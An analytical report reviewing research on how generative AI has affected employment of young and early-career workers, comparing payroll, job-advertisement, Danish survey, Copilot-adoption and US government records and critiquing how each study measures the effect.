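The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update of 21 October 2026 shows that the declines in exposed occupations had deepened further, but its figures for women suggest that the comparison with less exposed occupations is changing. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of early-career women has shrunk by 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed fifth, a difference of 5.8 points. In the latest year it fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth and by 3.6% in the least exposed, a difference of 1.8 points. The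 gap narrowed because employment worsened more in the least exposed fifth, which serves as the benchmark. For young men the difference narrowed less, from 5.2 points to 4.2. Women are more likely to work in the most exposed fifth, which employs 43.8% of the women in the lab's sample and 32.4% of the men.

### Why earlier versions said 13% and 16%

The first version of the study reported a relative decline of 13%, using data to July 2025. The November 2025 version reported 16%, using data to September. These figures and the current 19% are not directly comparable because the researchers changed how they measured the decline between versions.

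The older figures come from a regression that compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth inside the same firm in the same month. If a retailer has a bad year and cuts its young staff by 10% in every kind of job, that cut doesn't affect the result, because exposed and unexposed jobs shrink together. The retailer adds to the measured decline only if it cuts its young customer service staff by more than its young warehouse staff. But the 19% compares the top two fifths with the bottom three across all firms, and doesn't adjust for how each firm is doing overall. On this simpler measure, the figure for July 2025 was 15%, while the headline figure at the time was 13%.

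The published figure of 16% also contains a small arithmetic error. In the November version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a decline of 15 log points, a unit close to percentages when changes are small. Since e^−0.15 is 0.86, this is a fall of 14%. The 16% seems to come from e^0.15 = 1.16, which measures how much employment in unexposed jobs had risen relative to exposed ones.

For the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of occupations and filled in missing job titles, then reran the regression with the filters they had used in August 2025.

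| Within-firm decline at ages 22–25, in log points | August 2025 version | August 2026, same filters | August 2026, looser filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth fifth | 10.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Most exposed fifth | 11.7 | 5.3 (not significant) | 6.8 |

For the most exposed fifth, the old headline measure would now give about 5%. The researchers say they prefer the new one because it requires no modelling choices, which is a reasonable argument for simplicity. But the new measure gives 19%, and they adopted it in the same revision in which the old estimate shrank by more than half. They report the change, though mainly in an appendix. In their public summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say the revision raises legitimate questions about AI's role and how far the results generalise.

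The smaller number isn't necessarily more accurate. If a call-centre company loses its clients to chatbots and shrinks in every department, the regression counts the decline as a firm-wide change and removes it, even though AI was the cause. The method also needs firms with young workers in every fifth of occupations ranked by AI exposure. This excludes a small law firm that employs no young cleaners or labourers, and many graduates would like to start at such firms. The fourth fifth, which includes lawyers and financial analysts, shows a decline of 10 to 13 log points under all three versions. Some of the divergence therefore appears even within firms, but its size in the most exposed jobs is much less certain than the headlines suggested.

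Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that in the within-firm results, which allow for how each firm is doing overall, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier falls at least partly to other causes.

### Fewer hires at much the same pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare hires with separations by adding up a year of each and dividing each total by the headcount at the start of that year.

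Hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages, in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Among young workers, a gap in hiring rates has opened between exposed and less exposed occupations, while separation rates have fallen at least as much in the exposed ones. Neither the flow of young workers turning 26 nor the flow into other kinds of occupation changed enough to matter.

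Hiring depends partly on departures, because a firm that loses fewer people has fewer posts to refill. If nervous young programmers stop quitting, their employer will advertise fewer jobs even if it wants just as many programmers as before, and the number of young programmers will hold steady. In the exposed occupations, the number of young workers fell, so firms must have cut hiring by more than the drop in departures can explain. However, the researchers also cite an analysis of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

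Starting pay for young hires shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI, which makes it less likely that employment fell because young people lost interest in the exposed jobs. If they had turned away from programming or customer service, perhaps because they had read that AI would take those jobs, employers would have had to raise starting salaries to compete for the remaining candidates. Falling employment at steady pay looks more like weaker demand from employers who are reluctant to cut salaries. That weaker demand could come from AI, expensive credit or earlier overhiring.

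ADP's base salary figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age, and the differences are small compared with the divergence in employment.

### What people ask AI to do

The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from sorting occupations by how people use Claude. Anthropic classifies some uses as automating, such as pasting in error messages until a program works, and others as complementary, such as having work checked.

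Brynjolfsson and colleagues included three measures of AI use in each occupation in one regression: automating use, complementary use and overall use. They expressed each in standard deviations, or typical distances from the average occupation. At ages 22 to 25, each extra standard deviation of automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, over age 50. The estimate for the youngest group was still 8 points when they replaced the older release with Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026. Complementary use had no significant link with young workers' employment in either release, and a small positive link with employment among workers over 40.

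This pattern is harder to attribute to other causes than the headline gap is, because the effect of expensive credit on employment should not depend on whether accountants give Claude whole tasks or ask it to check their work. The apparent effect of AI also fades with age, which fits the idea that AI replaces beginners first.

But an occupation in which people delegate a lot to Claude probably has many routine written tasks, which firms can also send abroad or give to ordinary software. The decline could even have led people to use Claude more, because Anthropic collected the data after the decline had begun. A manager who has lost the budget for a junior analyst may use Claude to do the work.

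The evidence that complementary use protects jobs is weaker. In the older release, the occupations with the most complementary use include maintenance workers and registered nurses. Their employment may be growing because buildings need repairs and patients need care, regardless of how these workers use Claude. The researchers got similar results after dropping occupations with little Claude use, which partly answers this objection. With the newer releases, however, they describe the pattern for complementary use as mixed.

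Young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most for their size, and fell least in the states that use it least. It fell by 21% in the West and 7% in the South. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but states that use Claude heavily probably also have a large technology industry and plenty of remote work, so the comparison adds only a little evidence.

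The last evidence on mechanism comes from a test comparing taught and practical knowledge. The researchers scored occupations by having GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model, rate descriptions of 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge. They gave it examples they had sorted themselves, with programming and accounting under taught knowledge and negotiation and machine repair under practical knowledge. They then split occupations into high and low on each scale.

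Employment of older workers grew faster in occupations where practical knowledge was high, and this is the only result that remains when the researchers control for the share of graduates. For beginners, the occupations that score high for taught knowledge overlap so closely with those that require a degree that the test can't separate the effect of AI from other problems in graduate hiring.

### Degrees as a rival cause or as AI's route

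Graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs throughout the study largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. Without controls, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, the same comparison reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically significant. No other control, including those for interest rates and remote work, changes the gap nearly as much, and excluding technology firms also changes it little.

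Education may be a confounder. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and people who graduated after 2022 may have learned less than earlier graduates. If employers noticed, they would have become warier of hiring new graduates in every field, including those where AI is of little use. The 18 points would then combine AI's effect with a separate slump in graduate hiring, and the effect of AI alone would be 9 or 6 points, or perhaps lower.

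AI may also reduce junior employment specifically in occupations that employ graduates. Suppose it cuts junior employment by 20% in both accountancy and law and has no effect on cleaning. Accountancy has a slightly higher exposure score than law, and both employ mostly graduates. A researcher who compares only occupations with similar shares of graduates will compare accountancy with law, find no difference, and conclude that exposure does not matter, even though AI caused the whole decline in both. If AI does work this way, the figure of 18 is closer to the truth.

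Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young employment grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed, and this gap extends to workers up to age 30. Poor university teaching during the pandemic can't explain that gap. Among occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall, and the more exposed occupations did only slightly worse than the less exposed ones.

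The link between AI exposure and lost jobs is clearest in work that doesn't require a degree, which makes the study hard to use as proof of what graduates fear. Graduate work also shows losses, but they are spread fairly evenly across occupations with different exposure scores. One reason may be that hardly any graduate jobs have low exposure, so there is nothing to compare the exposed ones with. The estimate is also too imprecise to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval around the 9-point estimate runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of 1, so it includes both the full effect and no effect.

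### A decline that began in 2020

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models came into wide use. The 2026 revision looks more closely at the records since 2018 and complicates that claim. During the pandemic, young workers' employment held up much better in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, presumably because programmers, unlike restaurant cooks, could work from home. By mid-2020 the exposed group had gained about 13 points on its position in 2018 and 2019, and it has since lost about 30.

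The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and by November 2022 the exposed occupations were roughly back where they had started. The remaining 17 points came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the boom were merely unwinding, the decline should have stopped at the starting point, but it went past it and continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against attributing the whole fall to the end of the pandemic boom.

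The evidence does less to rule out a slower cause that was already at work. The exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 28 months before ChatGPT and 17 in the 43 months after it, or about 0.46 and 0.40 points a month, so the average decline was no faster after ChatGPT than before. Perhaps one cause ended in late 2022 and AI continued the decline at almost the same pace. Or perhaps something that began in 2020 has contributed throughout, with AI adding to it later. The researchers list remote work and poorer schooling as plausible contributors alongside AI.

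One result favours a later start. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted occupations by actual Claude use instead of the 2023 ratings. On that measure, the most exposed young workers kept up with the others before generative AI and fell behind only afterwards.

### The check against national surveys

ADP's clients differ from American employers as a whole, with more manufacturers and wholesalers, fewer shops and restaurants, and very few firms with under ten employees. Their young staff are also more likely to work in exposed jobs. In the payroll sample, 66% of women aged 22 to 25 work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with 41% in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey.

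To see whether the pattern holds nationally, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first used the monthly Current Population Survey, but it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month, and its estimates for such small groups often change by 20% from one month to the next. The annual survey is much larger, though its latest data are for 2024. In that survey, employment of young workers between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error that includes zero. The difference in the ADP records over the same period was 13.2 points.

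Differences in who counts as a worker explain almost none of this discrepancy. When the researchers limit the survey to full-time employees, the gap is 1.9 points. Some of the discrepancy may come from the Census Bureau revising its population estimates for 2024 to better account for migration, which changed respondents' weights. Without weights, the survey gap for full-time employees is 4.2 points, which still leaves about 9 points of the discrepancy unexplained.

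Most of the disagreement comes from a few sectors. The table shows growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Sector, workers aged 22–25, 2022 to 2024 | National survey | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −21.3 points | −23.1 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 points | −8.0 points |
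| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | +5.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 points | −7.4 points |

The two sources nearly agree on the sector in the first row, which is the one many graduates have in mind when they worry about office careers. It supplies 34% of the young workers in ADP's sample but only about 22% nationally, which helps explain why ADP's overall gap is larger. Exposed jobs in this sector did shrink in the survey, by 8% in two years, but more than half of the 21-point gap comes from 13% growth in the least exposed jobs.

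In the survey, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13% in schools, hospitals and public offices. Some of the beginners that banks and software companies did not hire may have gone there instead. If so, the national total of entry-level office jobs could hold up fairly well, but graduates who wanted to work in finance would still find fewer openings.

Beginners may also have gone to new companies, which the fixed set of firms leaves out. Total employment at the firms in the set also grew faster than in the country as a whole, by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US nonfarm payrolls. Young workers in exposed jobs still fall behind when firms can enter and leave the sample, and government employer records show a gap in the same direction by age and industry. The evidence that these workers are falling behind is therefore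 fairly strong, but the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

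## Firms that adopt AI compared with firms that do not

The payroll records show young workers falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, but they don't show which employers use it. Two insurers with identical staff get identical exposure scores, even if one gives every clerk a chatbot and the other bans chatbots. If AI is causing the gap, beginners should be doing worse at the insurer that uses chatbots. Economists have compared firms that use AI with firms that don't in the United States and in Denmark, and reached opposite conclusions.

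### American firms that recruit people to bring in AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted generative AI. The May 2026 version covers 65 million US workers at about 281,000 firms, using online profiles collected by the data firm Revelio Labs. They searched 199 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. A firm that placed at least one such advertisement counted as an adopter. There were 10,433 adopters, or 3.7% of firms, but they employed about 16% of the workers.

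"Juniors" here are people in the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels, whatever their age. Until late 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. A triple-difference estimate, which compares juniors with seniors inside the same firm, is also about 9%, so the result doesn't come from adopters shrinking at every level. The fall was larger among juniors from middle-ranking universities than among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

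Junior employment at adopters fell mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Fewer juniors left as well, but hiring fell by about four times as much as departures. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at 80%, which is much too high for adopters. Relative to other firms, adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter, and the 80% comes from dividing that four by the average for all firms, most of which are small. The average adopter hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so its junior hiring fell by closer to 25%.

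Even a quarter may be too high, because this calculation uses the number of hires rather than the percentage change. If every firm had cut junior hiring by 20%, the average adopter would have lost three hires and the average non-adopter fewer than one, and the difference would look like an effect of AI. The 9% figure for employment compares percentage changes, so it doesn't have this problem.

The comparison has a timing problem because it counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for an AI integrator at any point up to March 2025. Only about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022, yet junior employment in the group as a whole began to fall in the first quarter of 2023. The group therefore started to fall behind before most of its firms had adopted AI in this sense.

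Another test tracks junior employment before and after each firm's first such advertisement. It stayed level with that of other firms for the two years before the advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption affects junior employment. But the records end in March 2025, so the eight-quarter figure comes only from firms that had adopted by March 2023, a small part of the total.

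### How AI could help beginners and still reduce their jobs

Early trials found that AI tools helped novices most, which seems to conflict with firms employing fewer novices. Hosseini and Lichtinger offer a model in which both are true. It ranks a firm's tasks from simplest to hardest, with juniors doing those up to some point and seniors doing the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks and makes people faster at the others, juniors more than seniors.

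Take an invented law firm with 100 tasks, each needing one day of work a week. Juniors do the 60 easiest. Three things happen when AI arrives:

- **Displacement:** AI takes over the 15 easiest tasks, which removes 15 days of junior work.
- **Productivity:** Juniors become 25% more productive at their other 45 tasks, which now take 36 days, a saving of nine.
- **Reallocation:** Because juniors have gained more than seniors, the firm hands them five tasks that seniors used to do. These take four days.

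The firm's need for junior work changes from 60 days to

60 − 15 − 9 + 4 = 40.

The firm needs a third less junior work, even though AI has made every junior better at the job. Of these forces, only reallocation helps juniors, and it disappears if AI helps seniors just as much. Higher productivity reduces the need for junior work when a firm needs its tasks in fairly fixed proportions, as a lawsuit needs both research and a closing argument. A firm that can do more of the tasks that have become cheaper might want more juniors instead.

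The result depends heavily on the assumptions that AI takes over only junior tasks and that the firm's total output stays the same. If lower fees brought the law firm 50% more business, it would need 60 days of junior work again.

### What employers ask beginners to do

The model predicts that tasks AI can do will disappear from junior jobs. To test this, Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match 355,000 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to the standard O\*NET tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks exposed to AI became less common in adopters' junior advertisements, relative to those of other firms. The fall was 15 to 17 percentage points larger for the most exposed tasks than for the least exposed. For example, an adopter might still advertise for a junior paralegal but no longer list summarising documents as a duty.

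Senior advertisements showed no such fall. The evidence is weak, though, because the result for juniors is significant only at the 10% level and the difference between juniors and seniors is close to the usual 5% threshold.

They also checked whether senior tasks had started appearing in junior job advertisements and found no evidence of it. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a shift about as large as the loss of exposed tasks, so juniors may have gained some harder work that the test missed.

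In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied job content across the whole US economy, without separating adopters from other firms. They sampled 9.4 million job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and scored each one's exposure to AI from the tasks it listed, so a job's score could change when employers rewrote the advertisement. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

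Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer analyst jobs and more nursing jobs, or because they ask analysts to do different tasks. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline to changes in the mix of jobs, 39.5% to changed tasks within the same kinds of job, and the rest to both happening together. For senior jobs, the mix accounted for 71%. The two changes were more evenly balanced for junior jobs, so graduates may find fewer openings of the kind they trained for and different duties in those that remain.

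It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and technology firms then cut their recruiting for several reasons. Those cuts could explain much of the change in the mix of jobs, but they less obviously explain why an employer would rewrite the duties of a job it still wants to fill. However, an advertisement is only a rough guide to the work the new employee will do.

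### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) and Statistics Denmark surveyed about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. All worked in one of 11 occupations with high exposure to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

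People who used chatbots at work earned up to 9% more than similar colleagues who didn't, but that gap predates ChatGPT. Since then the two groups' earnings and hours have changed by almost the same amount, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Even daily users, and people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day, saw no difference in their earnings. But everyone in the survey had a job when the researchers drew the sample in June 2024, so the results don't cover graduates who had not been hired.

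Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that had adopted AI with those that had not. They counted a workplace as an adopter if its staff said that their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, as about 43% of employers did. Total hours changed no differently at adopters than elsewhere, to within 2%. The share of early-career workers also changed no differently, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs, so a third of a point is roughly 4% of their share. A relative fall of 9%, as in the American study, would have been about 0.7 points, large enough to detect in the Danish records.

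In Denmark, early-career employment declined in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. The early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that even the largest effect consistent with their data, applied to 43% of workplaces, would lower the overall share by only 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the fall.

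Employers seem to have changed their workers' tasks more than they have changed their workforce. Where employers had an active chatbot policy, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI-written text. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot now spend time detecting chatbot-written homework.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and those who moved tended to go into better-paid ones. The tools may have helped them make the move. People new to a job may also use chatbots more because they have more questions.

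### Why the two countries' results differ

The two studies define adoption differently. The American study counts firms that tried to recruit someone to build AI into their work, while the Danish study counts any firm that encouraged its staff to use chatbots. A company that pays a specialist to redesign its invoicing around AI is more likely to need fewer clerks than one whose manager emails staff to recommend ChatGPT. The Danish survey also didn't record when the encouragement began, so a workplace that started in autumn 2024 counts as an adopter for the whole period, though it had hardly any time to change its hiring.

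Some workers use chatbots without their employer's support, which makes the Danish comparison even less clear. At workplaces that offered no encouragement, training or chatbot of their own, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% did so daily. Where the employer offered only encouragement, 18% used one daily. If AI cut early-career jobs by 30% where everyone used it daily, and by proportionally less where fewer did, those jobs would fall by 5.4% at workplaces that offered only encouragement and by 2.1% at those that offered nothing. The study could miss a difference of 3.3 percentage points. The difference would be larger for workplaces that also provided training and a company chatbot, where 28% of workers used one daily, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect there either.

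The American comparison group must also contain many hidden users, meaning firms that use AI but are counted as non-adopters. The Atlanta Fed's *How much firms spending on AI and what will happen to headcounts* (2026) reports that 78% of US firms use AI, based on a survey of executives. The Census Bureau's broader survey puts the share at about 18%. Both figures are far above the 3.7% of firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger classed as adopters. Hidden users usually make an effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the effect that Hosseini and Lichtinger found.

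Differences between the countries probably matter less. Danish firms can hire and dismiss workers almost as easily as American ones, and Danish workers took up chatbots about as fast. Timing doesn't explain the different results either, since the American gap had reached 9% by mid-2024 and the Danish records run to the end of that year.

The Danish data are better because they come from the tax authorities, whereas Americans write their own online profiles and may be slow to add a new job. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the profiles again in April 2026 to catch late additions. But other researchers have used the same American profiles and found that adopters employ more beginners, so the choice of records can't fully explain why the studies disagree.

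### Firms that were already changing

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters can differ from other firms in other ways. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, adopters had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and far more of them were in technology or professional services. Among adopters' junior employees, 47% worked in jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 22% at other firms. Any shock to large technology employers after 2022 would therefore have affected adopters most.

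The researchers allow for separate trends among juniors and seniors in each industry. They also find that junior staff at AI-adopting firms had not suffered more than those at other firms after surprise interest-rate rises between 2015 and 2021, though no rise in those years was as steep as the one that began in 2022.

They argue against a boom and bust because junior employment at adopters had not surged beforehand. But it had surged in the most exposed junior jobs. Between early 2018 and late 2022, employment in these jobs grew by about 15% relative to the least exposed jobs, after subtracting the same difference at other firms. About half of that gain had gone by early 2025, which looks at least partly like the end of an expansion.

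Differences between firms that choose to adopt AI and those that don't can also make AI look good for beginners. In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) studied companies that bought Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers. Adoption was associated with a 3–5% higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers, and entry-level hires accounted for most of the increase. New hires also listed about 5% more non-programming skills and no fewer programming skills.

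The paper describes adoption only as "associated with" more hiring. A company that has won a large contract may buy Copilot and recruit programmers in the same month, without either causing the other. Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with Carpanelli, describes the team as researchers from LinkedIn and GitHub. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in the result.

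Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, measured AI adoption using card and bill payments from 21,559 US firms that are customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. Among the third of adopters that spent most per employee, entry-level headcount was 12% higher over the two years after adoption than at similar firms that adopted later. Adopters that spent less per employee saw no clear change in total headcount.

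Kharazian and colleagues find a rise of 12%, while Hosseini and Lichtinger find a fall of 9%, although both studies use the same Revelio profiles and the same two lowest levels of seniority. The most likely reason is that they picked out different firms. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and the adopters among them were already growing faster than other firms. Kharazian and colleagues try to account for this by comparing early adopters with later ones, but a young company that has just raised money may still start buying AI and hiring staff at the same time.

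### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show that simple comparisons can mislead badly. Their records cover 5,414 companies that employ 38% of US programmers, and include the month each company first bought Copilot. They began by comparing the buyers with companies that never bought it, before and after ChatGPT's release. Technical hiring at the buyers fell by 10% relative to the others, and technical headcount rose by 6.7%.

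Both numbers were largely the result of heavy recruiting in 2021 by the firms that later bought AI. Their later hiring looked low compared with that surge, while their headcount stayed high because the people they had recruited stayed in their jobs. A researcher could have presented either number as the effect of AI.

To get round this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of regular contract reviews at the 5,414 companies, all of which already paid GitHub to manage their code. These dates were set before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023, so the companies had not chosen them with AI in mind. Adding a new product takes less effort at a review, because a company's lawyers, security staff and buyers are already dealing with GitHub. Some companies had their review early in 2023 and others had to wait, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

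A year after its review, a company was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall must come from the 19 in every 100 companies that it prompted to buy, so those companies must have cut hiring by far more than 7.6%. Using quarterly data, Raymond and Dillon estimate that they cut it by 29%. But dividing the overall fall by such a small share magnifies noise, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%.

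The differences between jobs are more convincing evidence than the average effect. At the companies that the review prompted to adopt, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not detectably fall. Junior hiring did not fall in technical jobs that involve little coding. Hiring of accountants did not fall either, though it probably would have in a general hiring freeze. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring, so the yearly budget round is an unlikely cause. Separations, which include both quits and layoffs, did not rise.

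| Study | Adopters | Compared with | Result for beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms that advertised for an AI integrator | Other US firms | Junior employment 9% lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | Other Danish workplaces | No detectable change |
| Baird and colleagues | Companies that bought Copilot | Companies without it | More entry-level software hiring |
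| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms that spend most on AI per employee | Similar firms that adopted later | Entry-level headcount 12% higher |
| Raymond and Dillon | Companies that bought Copilot because of a contract review | Companies awaiting their review | Hiring of junior software engineers about 40% lower |

Raymond and Dillon deal best with the problem of selection, and their result supports the graduates' fear, at least for programmers at large companies. Technical hiring at these companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. They estimate that Copilot accounts for between a tenth and a half of that fall, depending on how closely other adopters' reactions matched those of companies that the reviews prompted to adopt it. Their result therefore doesn't make AI the main cause. Some of the beginners whom these companies didn't hire may also have found work at smaller firms.

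This estimate of the effect's size may already be out of date, because the data end in mid-2025, and until then Copilot mainly completed code as people typed and answered their questions. Systems that take on whole tasks could begin to affect experienced engineers too.

### Cutting hiring before AI can do the work

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, the gap opened within months of ChatGPT's release, which seems too soon for firms to have handed over much junior work to AI. They suggest that firms acted on what they expected AI to do. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors, loses ten a year and expects to need only 80 in two years. It can keep replacing the leavers and dismiss 20 people later, or stop replacing them now and dismiss nobody. Stopping now is cheaper if dismissals are costly, even if AI can't yet do any of the work.

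Some evidence fits this account. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring because it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI.

More recent surveys suggest that executives still expect AI to affect employment more than it has so far. Those in the Atlanta Fed survey said it had had little effect, but expected it to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years. Firms would probably spread the cuts across age groups, but if all of them fell on workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of the payroll sample, that group would shrink by about a sixth. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies expect to cut routine clerical posts in particular, and some office careers begin in those posts.

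Anticipation of AI's effects could also explain why the American and Danish results differ. If Danish employers held back on hiring because of what they had read about AI, young workers would lose out at adopters and non-adopters alike. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero, and they list such hiring freezes, along with the wider economy, as possible causes of the Danish decline. Their result is good evidence that chatbots had not replaced many beginners at workplaces that encouraged their use, but much weaker evidence on whether AI had made employers in general more cautious.

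This explanation is hard to disprove because it fits almost any timing, and Hosseini and Lichtinger say they can't test it directly. It does imply that junior hiring should recover if firms find they expected too much of AI. But at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied, hiring began to fall about five months after the contract review, as Copilot spread among their programmers. Expectations that all the companies shared would have cancelled out in that comparison, so at least some of the fall seems to have come with the software itself.

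## US government employer records and the comparison with earlier recessions

ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and people choose whether to post a career profile online, so the payroll and adopter studies may not represent American employers in general. Government records represent them much better, because nearly every private employer has to report what it pays each worker. These records show that young workers have lost ground since 2022 in industries exposed to AI. They also show losses of about the same size after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

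### What employers report

Every quarter, US employers report each employee's pay to their state, which uses the figures to run its unemployment insurance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)* turn these reports into counts of jobs, hires and separations. The reports cover over 97% of private employment, according to Hayward's (2022) training course for QWI users. They leave out the self-employed.

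The reports contain earnings but no job titles or dates, so the bureau infers hires and separations from when people were paid. It counts a worker as a hire if an employer paid her this quarter but not last quarter, and as a separation if the employer paid her this quarter but not the next.

The public tables divide workers by age, state and detailed industry, but not by occupation. One cell might hold everyone aged 22 to 24 who works for an insurance company in Ohio. An industry's exposure therefore has to be an average across its workers. If 60% of them had jobs with an exposure of 0.5 and the other 40% had jobs with an exposure of 0.1, the industry's exposure would be 0.34. The tables also have no education data for people under 25, so each cell for those ages mixes graduates with people who never went to college.

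An industry's exposure is a fairly weak guide to whether its employers use AI. Haltiwanger, Foster, Stinson and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure and Adoption Among U.S. Firms*, compared 14 exposure scores with firms' own answers about AI use. A firm one standard deviation higher in exposure was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to use AI, depending on the score. The difference shrank to 1 to 8 points after they controlled for the year and the branch of industry. A highly exposed cell therefore contains many employers that don't use AI, so its results probably understate any effect of using it.

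### A sudden fall in hiring

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, followed 22- to 24-year-olds through these records. After statistical adjustment, their employment fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry-state cells over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. The fall is smaller than the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records, but Tucker studied a period ending a year earlier and grouped people by industry, which mixes exposed jobs with unexposed ones.

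Most of the loss came from reduced hiring, which dropped immediately and stayed low. Tucker found that higher exposure went with fewer hires of young workers and lower employment among them within most sectors. This suggests that a slump in technology or finance doesn't explain the result, even though a handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth.

Tucker's comparison of young workers with older ones gives less clear results. Employment, hiring and separations all show some signs of shifting around the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. Tucker suggests that remote work may have contributed, along with rising education levels in exposed occupations. For example, if more of these jobs now go to people with a master's degree, fewer 23-year-olds would hold them, even if AI had no effect.

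Two measures do break sharply at the end of 2022, even in comparison with older workers in the same industries: the number of jobs young workers gain at growing workplaces, and the number of replacement hires, which are hires beyond those that make a workplace bigger. If an office hires 12 people in a quarter and ends it with two more staff, ten of the hires were replacements. A sudden drop in replacement hires means that employers stopped refilling some of the posts young people had left. A slow trend such as rising education would not produce a sudden break.

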